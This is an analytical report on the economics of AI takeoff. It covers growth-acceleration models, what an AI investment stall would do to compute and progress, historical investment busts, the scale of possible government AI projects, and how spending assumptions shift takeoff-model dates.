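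Whether growth can keep accelerating like this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Trammell and Korinek's version, machines do the research:

growth of technology ∝ (research capital)^ξ / (technology)^β

A higher ξ means that extra machines speed up research more, and a higher β means that each advance makes the next one harder. Reinvestment strengthens the loop because better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machines. If output is proportional to technology × K^α, growth accelerates without limit when

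ξ / (1 − α) > β

Capital's exponent α measures how much production depends on machines. Doubling technology lets the economy support 2.8 times as much capital when α is one third, and about 1,000 times as much when α is 0.9. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that implies a ratio of ξ to β of about one third for the economy as a whole. Growth would then accelerate without limit once α passed two thirds, well before machines did everything. A more optimistic estimate of three fifths, which allows for copying the best AI researchers, lowers the threshold to 40%. Both estimates are based on human research, and no one knows how well large numbers of AI researchers would work in parallel.

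*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several industries whose discoveries help one another. It separates a technological loop, in which progress in one field speeds up research in others, from an economic loop, in which higher output finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth still heads toward infinity within six years, although land, energy and building time would stop it long before that.

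Jones and Tonetti also find that reinvestment and research can reinforce each other strongly enough for growth to keep accelerating. One of their paths ends in infinite income, but for the first 75 years it looks almost the same as a path in which people always do a few tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The two papers thus disagree more about the speed of automation than about this feedback loop, and their forecasts should diverge visibly within a decade.

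## What happens if investment stalls before AI pays for itself?

Until AI earns enough to finance its own growth, that growth depends on investors. An investment stall occurs when AI spending stops growing or falls before AI has delivered transformative returns. Spending could plateau because returns disappoint, or fall in a bust because companies can no longer raise money. A slowdown would be milder, with spending still growing but less quickly, because each expansion costs more and takes longer than the last.

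Takeoff models handle slowdowns in investment much better than stalls. The spending caps in Bio Anchors and the FTM slow spending growth. A user could represent a plateau by entering a growth rate of zero, but neither model would produce one on its own. In both, spending falls only if the economy shrinks.

*GATE* comes closest to allowing a bust. Its chips wear out, so the world's stock of compute shrinks whenever the planner invests too little to replace them. But the planner has little reason to underinvest. The uncertainty add-on makes the planner more cautious, but AI in the simulation always turns out to be capable of full automation, so returns never fall short of expectations. Because GATE also leaves out lenders, a modeler who wants to study a bust has to impose one from outside the model.

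### Longer waits between expansions

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would probably slow soon, even without a crisis. Investors don't know what AI will earn, and a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if they overestimated those earnings. They are more likely to expand about tenfold, put the resulting AI on the market, and see the returns before paying for the next expansion.

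Each of these waits is longer than the last because larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the finished model, for different amounts of investment by a single developer.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
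| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

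A five-year delay seems long under these assumptions. If the next tenfold increase took one year longer than the trend implies, and the one after that took two years longer, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion in about 2033. Epoch AI also considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months, which would put the date in late 2031.

Companies can sometimes build data centers much faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size would typically take one to two years. Better benchmarks might also let investors judge an AI's earning power before it goes on sale. The argument concerns a developer's total compute, but Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that total.

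The weakest step is the assumption that investors wait to see the results of one project before starting the next. Long lead times delay every project, but they slow growth only if investors wait in this way. A company that starts a larger project every year will also finish a larger one every year, even if each takes five years. This is closer to what has happened since. By late 2026, Anthropic had committed to years of payments for compute, long before it could know what most of that compute would earn. Companies that don't wait can grow faster, but if returns disappoint, they will have years of unfinished projects to pay for.

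### What slower compute growth does to AI progress

Companies may sharply cut investment in larger models if AI revenue doesn't arrive, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, and without that growth, progress would depend more on better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much progress would slow. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An AI agent has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months.

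In their model, time horizon depends only on effective training compute. Developers raise algorithmic efficiency, A, by running experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute they use for experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. Then

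growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

The term ε is the percentage by which time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of time horizon will remain proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would lengthen the doubling time of time horizon from seven months to fourteen.

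One check on ε compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms and differ mainly in compute. A single value of ε, about 0.45, fitted both families well, but the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

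The delays get longer if ε falls as models grow, which the leveling-off in the two families suggests may happen. In that case, a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the slowdown may come later or be milder than in the study. Developers also now put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* argues that this will change the relationship between compute and time horizon, which would make older trends a poor guide.

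The rule also can't describe a bust. If research compute shrank by 20%, the rule would predict a shorter time horizon, but developers would still have their algorithms and trained models. In the study's own equation for algorithms, efficiency keeps improving as long as anyone runs experiments, though more and more slowly.

### Could software progress make up for it?

Whitfill and colleagues' model rules out a software-only feedback loop, in which AI finds better algorithms that produce better AI, all on the same chips. The model treats experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress, so even unlimited numbers of AI researchers would achieve nothing extra without more compute. They also tested the effect of adding human researchers. If the number of researchers kept growing while compute growth halved, time horizon growth would slow by about 45% instead of 50%. That test doesn't include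 AI researchers, who could multiply much faster than people.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could already accelerate if compute and human labor stayed fixed. They measure capabilities with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would accelerate if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest the productivity gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents became available.

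At 9%, software would keep improving during a stall, but progress would gradually slow. The estimate is rough because AI companies publish little of the data needed to make it. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% has been rising lately, so a stall in 2027 could slow AI much more than one in 2030. Even if AI research passes the threshold, the acceleration may be brief, because AI might quickly improve the parts of training where it can easily check its own work and then have to wait for progress on the rest.

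### How earlier investment booms ended

Investors have overbuilt new networks before. British railway shares peaked in 1845, but construction spending kept rising until 1847, because companies had already started their lines and shareholders still owed them money for their shares. By 1850, spending had fallen by more than half. Many shareholders lost heavily, but the network had roughly tripled since 1843, to about 6,000 miles, and trains ran on it for generations.

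The telecom bust was faster. US telecom companies cut their capital spending from roughly $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003. They had borrowed to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that grew more slowly than they expected, and by some estimates less than 5% of the long-distance fiber was in use. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fiber network, listed more than $20 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in 2002. Investors later bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. The cables still worked, and the new owners could offer cheap capacity to internet companies over the following decade.

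AI chips left over from a stall would be much less durable. At GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year, they would keep only about a fifth of their value if demand took five years to recover. The buildings and grid connections would last, but they make up only a small part of a data center's cost.

In another respect, AI compute is better placed than the fiber was. Most of the fiber had no traffic to carry, whereas AI companies in 2026 can't get enough chips. If funding ran out while users still wanted more AI than data centers could supply, the existing chips would stay in use and keep bringing in revenue. A bust caused by weak demand would look more like the telecom bust.

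### What a stall would leave behind

Even a severe fall in spending might not shrink the world's stock of AI compute. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. When a stock grows this fast, most of it is new, so replacing old chips takes only a small part of spending.

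The table applies GATE's rule for the compute stock, with 30% depreciation a year. It assumes that FLOP per dollar improves at an instantaneous rate of 28% and that the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year. Each row gives the stock as a multiple of its size when spending changes.

| What happens to annual spending | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing at its old pace | 3.3 | 10.9 | 36 |
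| Spending stops growing | 2.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Spending halves and stays there | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Spending falls 80% and stays there | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Spending falls 90% and stays there | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If AI spending halved, as telecom spending did, compute would still nearly triple in three years. It would shrink at first only if spending fell by more than about 80%. Lower chip prices would further soften the effect of a spending cut, since the same money would buy more chips.

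Even a plateau, though, would leave the world after three years with about a seventh of the compute it would have had on the old trend. Compute would be growing 46% a year by then. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, if research compute grew at the same rate, time horizon would double roughly every 22 months instead of every seven. In the long run, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, and a tenfold increase would take about eight years instead of two. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov similarly expects that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, Nesov expects developers to need until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in the compute used for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

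A stall in investment could affect the largest training runs more than the world's total compute. A company short of money can cancel an experiment or a training run within weeks, but it needs to keep serving paying customers, so research would shrink first, even while total compute grew. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore train a much larger model by running fewer experiments, though its algorithms would then improve more slowly.

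Trained staff and algorithms would remain too. Laid-off researchers could move to universities, competitors or new companies, and cheap secondhand compute would let them try ideas that large developers had passed over. Published algorithms don't depreciate, but unpublished ones may be lost if the company that holds them fails.

### What could restart spending

Cheap compute would help investment recover. If the cost of renting chips fell by half, some AI services that had lost money would become profitable, and the companies offering them would eventually need more chips. Better algorithms would have the same effect by letting each chip serve more customers. An impressive new capability could also change investors' minds, as ChatGPT did, and governments could fund AI if private investors didn't.

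A two-year bust could hold back compute for much longer than two years, because compute wouldn't recover as soon as spending did. Chipmakers and makers of power equipment would probably cancel expansions during the bust, and Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. The first investors to return could rent idle capacity, but once that ran out, they would have to wait for new factories.

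Lower interest rates might soften the effects of a stall. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a slower buildout to reduce inflation and long-term interest rates, according to *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). The market strategist Ed Yardeni considers tighter finance healthy for the boom, because companies would choose their projects more carefully and be less likely to overbuild. By that reasoning, an early slowdown would be better than a later bust.

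### Signs of a stall in late 2026

Spending has not stalled yet. The largest companies are still increasing it, and Microsoft, which still has positive free cash flow, says its spending growth will speed up. But forecasters disagree widely about how long this will last. Read reports in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* that in July 2026 the investment bank UBS expected hyperscalers' spending to grow only 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. TrendForce's October forecast of 60% growth in 2027 covers more companies, but the wider coverage can hardly explain such a large gap. Forecasts of AI spending have mostly been too low, which is a reason to doubt UBS's figure for 2027. It is a weaker reason to doubt the 2028 figure, because companies now depend far more on outside money.

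Even some optimistic projections show investment leveling off. Ma reports a projection that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. If spending stayed at that level, the world would follow the second row of the table from 2027 onward.

The clearest strain is in finance. Alphabet invested $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had free cash flow of −$9 billion, Subhani reports. Meta plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Borrowing costs have soared for neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI compute. In December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' 2027–2030 capital spending by about 40%, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It cut its forecasts for hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon by only 2% to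 11%.

Trouble at the neoclouds could spread, because AI companies now borrow in many markets. They sell ordinary corporate bonds, high-risk "junk" bonds, and securities that pay investors out of data center rents. In *'We could hit a wall'* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader warns that all these markets could fall together if artificial general intelligence takes longer than lenders expect. A hyperscaler with large profits from other businesses could keep building through such a crisis, but a neocloud that has to refinance its debt might not be able to.

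A fall in share prices would be weaker evidence of a stall. Benjamin Todd points out that share prices can crash without investment falling much, whereas a lasting decline in compute investment would slow AI. British railway companies kept increasing construction for two years after their shares peaked. AI companies' long contracts could similarly keep spending up after share prices fall, so capital spending may be one of the last figures to show a stall. New orders for chips, neoclouds' borrowing costs and the rent for older chips should change sooner.

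## How much more could governments spend than private investors?

A government can keep paying for compute when private investors stop, because it can tax and borrow for projects that never earn a profit. People who expect this usually cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as precedents. Companies already spend far more on AI than either would cost today, so a government might change who controls the compute more than how much of it exists.

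### Past mobilizations

Spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo each peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about fifteen times the original estimate, and Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen years. Cotra's estimate for Apollo is higher, at 3.6% of GDP over four years, or 0.9% a year. Epoch AI uses 0.8%, but for all of NASA. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in the peak year, so the Congressional Research Service's figures imply about 0.6% for all of NASA.

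Governments spend far more during total war. The United States devoted more than 40% of GDP to defense in 1943 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020).

The table converts these shares using a US GDP of $33.6 trillion, which Furman's figures imply for the third quarter of 2026.

| | Share of US GDP | Equivalent per year in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
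| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $134 billion |
| Apollo program, peak year | 0.4% | $134 billion |
| All of NASA, peak year | 0.6–0.8% | $200–270 billion |
| US data center investment, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | $840 billion |
| US defense, 1943–44 | over 40% | over $13 trillion |

Private AI spending probably passed the spending peaks of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program in 2025, when the four largest technology companies spent roughly $266 billion on AI. It could soon be much higher. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) reports that analysts expect hyperscalers' capital expenditure to be about 3% of US GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. A new Manhattan Project that left private spending unchanged would add only 16% to today's US data center investment.

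No single AI developer has yet matched the Manhattan Project's peak spending, but OpenAI would pass it in 2027 if it spends the $145 billion that its forecasts imply. The Manhattan Project also had one goal, while AI companies divide their money between developing competing models and serving customers.

Wartime spending shows how much more a government could raise in an extreme emergency. At the wartime level of 40% of GDP, the United States alone would spend more than the FTM's cap for the whole world, 10% of GWP. But the wartime figure includes soldiers' pay, and chipmakers can't convert ordinary factories the way munitions makers did. Money on this scale would mostly raise prices at first. In GATE, if the world is adding compute equal to half its existing stock each year, spending sixteen times as much buys only about three times as much new compute.

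### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

In November 2024, a US commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimate how large a training run such a program could carry out by the end of 2027. They assume that the project has enough political support and that the government starts it, combines private companies' AI compute, and spends a share of GDP similar to what it spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

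The larger budget is $244 billion a year for three years, with 20% set aside for costs other than hardware. Each dollar is assumed to buy 30% more computing power every year. If the project used all its chips on one run for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed, it could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho check this by extrapolating Nvidia's revenue. If the project had most of the AI chips in the United States by the end of 2027, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimate that these chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹ under the assumptions of their first method. Their headline estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 500 times that of the largest run when they wrote. Epoch AI had previously expected companies to reach this scale around 2030.

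Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could direct enough of it to one place.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low because they seem to have reduced the chips' power use to match the 40% utilization rate, which they list among the estimate's assumptions. But a chip can draw close to full power while performing only 40% of its theoretical maximum operations. Without that reduction, the project would need 18.5 gigawatts. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expects data centers to need about 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, which would put the project's needs at 15 gigawatts. Both figures are only a little over 1% of US generating capacity,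 but they exceed the new gas capacity that Berg and Ho rely on.

They name other problems too. A war over Taiwan could both start a national project and cut off its chip supply. Large purchases would raise chip prices. Developers also have to run a series of experiments before a much larger training run, and extra money can't shorten all of them.

Private spending has since passed the project's budget of $732 billion over three years. The four largest technology companies will have spent roughly $800 billion on AI across 2025 and 2026.

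The largest training runs haven't caught up in the same way. Epoch AI puts the largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 4% of what the project would have. A 100-day run there would reach about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same assumptions. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, a seventh of the project's total. A company could narrow the gap by linking several sites for one run, but the rest of the gap exists because the chips are split among many companies.

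### A larger total or a larger share

The largest project or training run can get more compute if more spending raises the total or if pooling raises its share of that total. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even if the country built no extra data centers. Training compute has been growing roughly fivefold a year, so the largest runs would happen about a year earlier.

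Pooling existing chips can happen only once, unlike faster spending growth, and the gain depends on how divided the chips are beforehand. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI has 5% to 10%. The United States has about three quarters, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). A US project that took all of the country's compute would therefore have about five times as much as Google, or about two and a half times as much if it left half for companies to serve their customers. Shutting down those services would cut off the revenue that pays for new data centers.

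### What a state can add besides money

A government can put its own orders first. The Defense Production Act lets US officials require companies to fill government orders before others, and they invoked it more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Manhattan Project used a similar system to prioritize its orders. Berg and Ho suggest using the act to obtain power equipment or take electricity from existing plants near a data center.

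Priority access to chips matters more when supply is short. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can build AI compute, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A government that used its priority would get its chips sooner while delaying deliveries to other buyers. The US government would have less power over foreign suppliers, including TSMC, than over American companies.

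Faster permits could increase total spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as growing constraints on US data centers. A government could overrule some local objections, approve power lines faster or offer federal land. This would most help projects that have chips but are waiting for electricity.

Guaranteed purchases could persuade manufacturers to expand. Suppose a memory factory costs $20 billion and would earn $30 billion if the AI boom lasts, but only $8 billion if it ends. At even odds, the expected earnings are $19 billion, so the manufacturer doesn't build. If the government promises to buy enough memory that the factory would earn $15 billion even if the boom ends, the expected earnings rise to $22.5 billion and the factory becomes worth building. The government pays $7 billion if the boom ends and nothing if it lasts.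 Such a promise could raise output by much more than its expected cost, but only once the factory is built, which takes years.

### National projects in AI scenarios

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start some form of national project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AI would become too important to national security to leave to startups, and that the companies might work for the government much as defense contractors do. Using newer data, Berg and Ho find that a data center of the size expected for about 2028 could train a model with ten times as much compute as Aschenbrenner estimated. A national project would therefore be more powerful than he thought, but private companies can also get further without one.

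*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes more use of pooling. Dean expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. China's share stays around 12%, but China gradually pools its compute in one national effort, so the part it uses to develop general AI rises from about 2% of the world total to 12%. Pooling therefore multiplies the compute for China's effort by six, on top of the growth in the world total.

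Dean expects the leading American company to increase its share to 15–20% without a government order, as it attracts revenue and investment. China would then have about 12 million H100-equivalents for general AI at the end of 2027, compared with 15 to 20 million for the American leader. The AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to explain how China could stay within three to six months of the United States with a fifth as much compute.

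In one of the scenario's two endings, the US president responds by using the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the compute owned by the leader's American rivals to the leader, whose share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%. A 100-day training run using all of this compute would take 14% of the world's annual compute, above the FTM's limit of about 10%. That limit describes what a company could plausibly do, so a modeler who expects a national project would have to raise it.

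Dean forecast that the world would spend $600 billion on AI data centers in 2026, but the actual figure is probably between $760 billion and $1 trillion. China's ability to pool compute now looks like the more doubtful assumption, because China has so little compute.

### Public programs in 2026

Public programs for chips and AI remain small compared with private spending. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $53 billion for chip manufacturing and research. China started the third round of its national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) and a separate AI investment fund in 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). These programs run for several years and support much besides AI, yet together they total less than two months of the four largest American technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026.

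The Atlantic Council reports that later budgets for the main US science agencies were well below what Congress had authorized. It also cites a Stanford report that academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. CNAS wants Congress to give much more money to the National AI Research Resource, which provides compute for public research. That would help universities, but it would fall far short of a national project to build the most capable AI.

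China's published funds understate its public support, because local governments, state banks and state-owned power companies also help pay for data centers. Chinese companies still spend far less than American ones. *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that analysts expect Chinese hyperscalers to invest $84 billion in AI infrastructure, about a tenth of the American total. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years.

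In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2 in the United States. Their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it had installed. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

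The gap between the largest sites will probably widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the Horinger site by early 2028, which would be 4% of what Meta expects to have at Hyperion by then.

More money wouldn't quickly close this gap, because US export controls keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-speed memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

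China has plenty of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast power buildout that could help China narrow the gap. Cheap power lets China run less efficient chips. Horinger, for example, uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, three times what Dean forecast for the world's AI data centers in 2026. But extra power can't replace chips that China is unable to make or buy.

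The US government's most prominent agreement with AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments signed on September 29, 2026. Six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The accord gives officials a working relationship with the companies whose compute a national project would need, though it does not pool that compute or give the companies public money.

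### Mobilization or restraint

The main reason to expect governments to mobilize is fear of a rival. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo were both responses to perceived threats, first from Germany and then from the Soviet Union. A Chinese breakthrough or an AI-assisted attack could prompt a similar response in the United States. Governments might also step in if private finance failed, because they wouldn't want a rival to keep building while their own companies stopped. In either case, they could afford a project costing 0.4% of GDP.

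But a threat doesn't always produce a large program. In 1977, four years after the Arab oil embargo, President Carter called the effort to solve the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war," yet federal spending on energy technology research peaked at 0.1% of GDP. According to the Congressional Research Service, energy research differed from the earlier programs because it had several conflicting goals and private customers had to want the results. AI shares both features. People disagree about what counts as general AI, whereas building a bomb and landing on the moon were clear goals, and most of today's compute serves commercial customers.

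Officials also have less reason to pay for something companies are already buying. The Manhattan Project needed public money because no company would have built an atomic bomb on its own. If government spending only replaced private spending, the total wouldn't rise.

Local voters have already blocked or limited data centers, and the federal government restricts chip exports to China. These export controls have probably changed the distribution of compute more than any public AI budget has. A serious accident or large job losses could lead to tighter limits at home, although fear of falling behind China would make national politicians reluctant to impose them. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide here because Congress funded it in secret, and a government couldn't hide data centers that use as much electricity as a large city.

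A government could also mobilize and restrain at the same time, by limiting most companies while giving their chips to one project. If pooling raised the leading project's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, as in *AI 2027*, the project would have as much compute as before even if the world total fell by 60%. Takeoff models that link the largest training run closely to total spending would not capture this shift in share. In the next few years, while chips are scarce, a national project would probably speed up the largest training runs much more than it increased the world's supply of compute.

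## How far do spending assumptions move the date and length of takeoff?

Takeoff models have two main outputs, the date of full automation and the length of takeoff, and a change in spending can affect them differently. For example, if extra spending brings the start of takeoff forward by three years but full automation forward by only one, takeoff lasts two years longer even though it ends sooner.

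### The FTM's dates

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the FTM 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges that Davidson chose. The table gives results from their *Monte Carlo analysis*.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-up | 2026 | 2036 | 2083 |
| AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 2027 | 2038 | 2088 |
| AI could automate 100% of cognitive tasks | 2029 | 2043 | 2100 or later |
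| Takeoff length | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |

The median takeoff is shorter than the five years between the two median dates because each median comes from a different run. The takeoff lengths also leave out the 11% of runs in which full automation doesn't arrive before 2100.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median length of 3.6 years, presumably from another set of runs. The two sets of dates differ by about two years, as much as Davidson thinks spending moves the date.

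Wake-up came before 2024 in only about 1% of the runs. If the boom that began that year was the wake-up, it came much earlier than the FTM predicted. In the FTM, an early wake-up is a sign that AI is easy to build, because wake-up happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks. But the investors of 2024 were reacting to much weaker AI, so their spending is only weak evidence that full automation will be easy or come early.

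### Spending compared with other assumptions

Davidson tested how much each input matters by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. His summary for Open Philanthropy ranks the seven inputs with the largest effect on takeoff length. The compute needed for full automation comes first, followed by the gap between 20% and full automation. Four others concern how productive research is and how easily AI can take it over, and the remaining one is how far extra computation at runtime can replace training. The wake-up trigger, spending growth after wake-up and the spending caps are not among the seven.

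Davidson also estimates how much several assumptions change the date of full automation.

| Change in assumptions | Full automation arrives earlier by |
|---|---|
| Median compute needed is 10³¹ FLOP, not 10³⁶ | about 10 years |
| AI speeds up research and economic growth | about 6 years |
| Extra computation at runtime can replace some training | about 5 years |
| Algorithms improve faster than Davidson assumes | 2–5 years |
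| Spending follows the FTM, not Bio Anchors | about 2 years |

The two years for spending combine the FTM's faster spending growth after wake-up with its higher limit on the cost of one run.

The ranking may understate the importance of spending. Davidson expects fast spending growth in one area of AI to go with fast growth in the others. The 10,000 runs reflect this correlation, but the ranking comes from changing one input at a time, so the spending rates together could matter more than their individual ranks suggest. An input's rank also depends on how wide a range Davidson gave it. He allowed for enormous uncertainty about the compute needed for full automation, but considered spending growth outside 10% to 40% a year surprising. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis."

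### What each spending assumption does

A simplified calculation based on Davidson's figures shows where the effects come from. The gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Developers can cross one of these by giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's compute. Growth in world spending, better chips and better algorithms have to supply the other three, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year:

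takeoff length = (gap − room to raise the share) / speed from everything else

With these numbers, takeoff lasts (4 − 1) / 0.4 = 7.5 years. The formula works as long as the share reaches its maximum before takeoff ends. It leaves out AI's help with research.

The table gives rough estimates from this calculation. The dates also include the two years or so between wake-up and the start of takeoff.

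| Change in the FTM's assumptions | Full automation | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| After wake-up, world compute spending grows 40% a year, not 22% | 1.5 years earlier | 1.2 years shorter |
| After wake-up, world compute spending grows 10% a year, not 22% | 1.4 years later | 1.1 years longer |
| Wake-up comes one year later | 4–5 months later | 2 months shorter |
| The largest run can use 30% of world compute, not 10% | 1.2 years earlier | 1.2 years shorter |
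| The cap on compute spending is 30% of GWP, not 10% | usually no change | usually no change |

By comparison, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to eight would make takeoff ten years longer.

A late wake-up has little effect because the largest run reaches its maximum share of compute before full automation in either case. The lasting loss is mostly in chip research. In the earlier research-lag example, chips improve at 61% a year ten years after wake-up, up from 26% before it. Delaying wake-up by a year loses that difference of 35 percentage points, plus about eight from slower growth in spending and algorithms. By then effective compute is growing at more than 110% a year, so developers make up the loss in four or five months.

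The start of takeoff is delayed by about seven months, which is more than the end is delayed, because the share is still rising when takeoff begins. Takeoff therefore becomes slightly shorter.

By these figures, raising the trigger from 6% of tasks to 10% would delay wake-up by about a year and a half and full automation by about seven months. The effect is probably larger in the full model, because after wake-up developers also assign much more compute to AI that does research.

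### Why early spending can make takeoff longer

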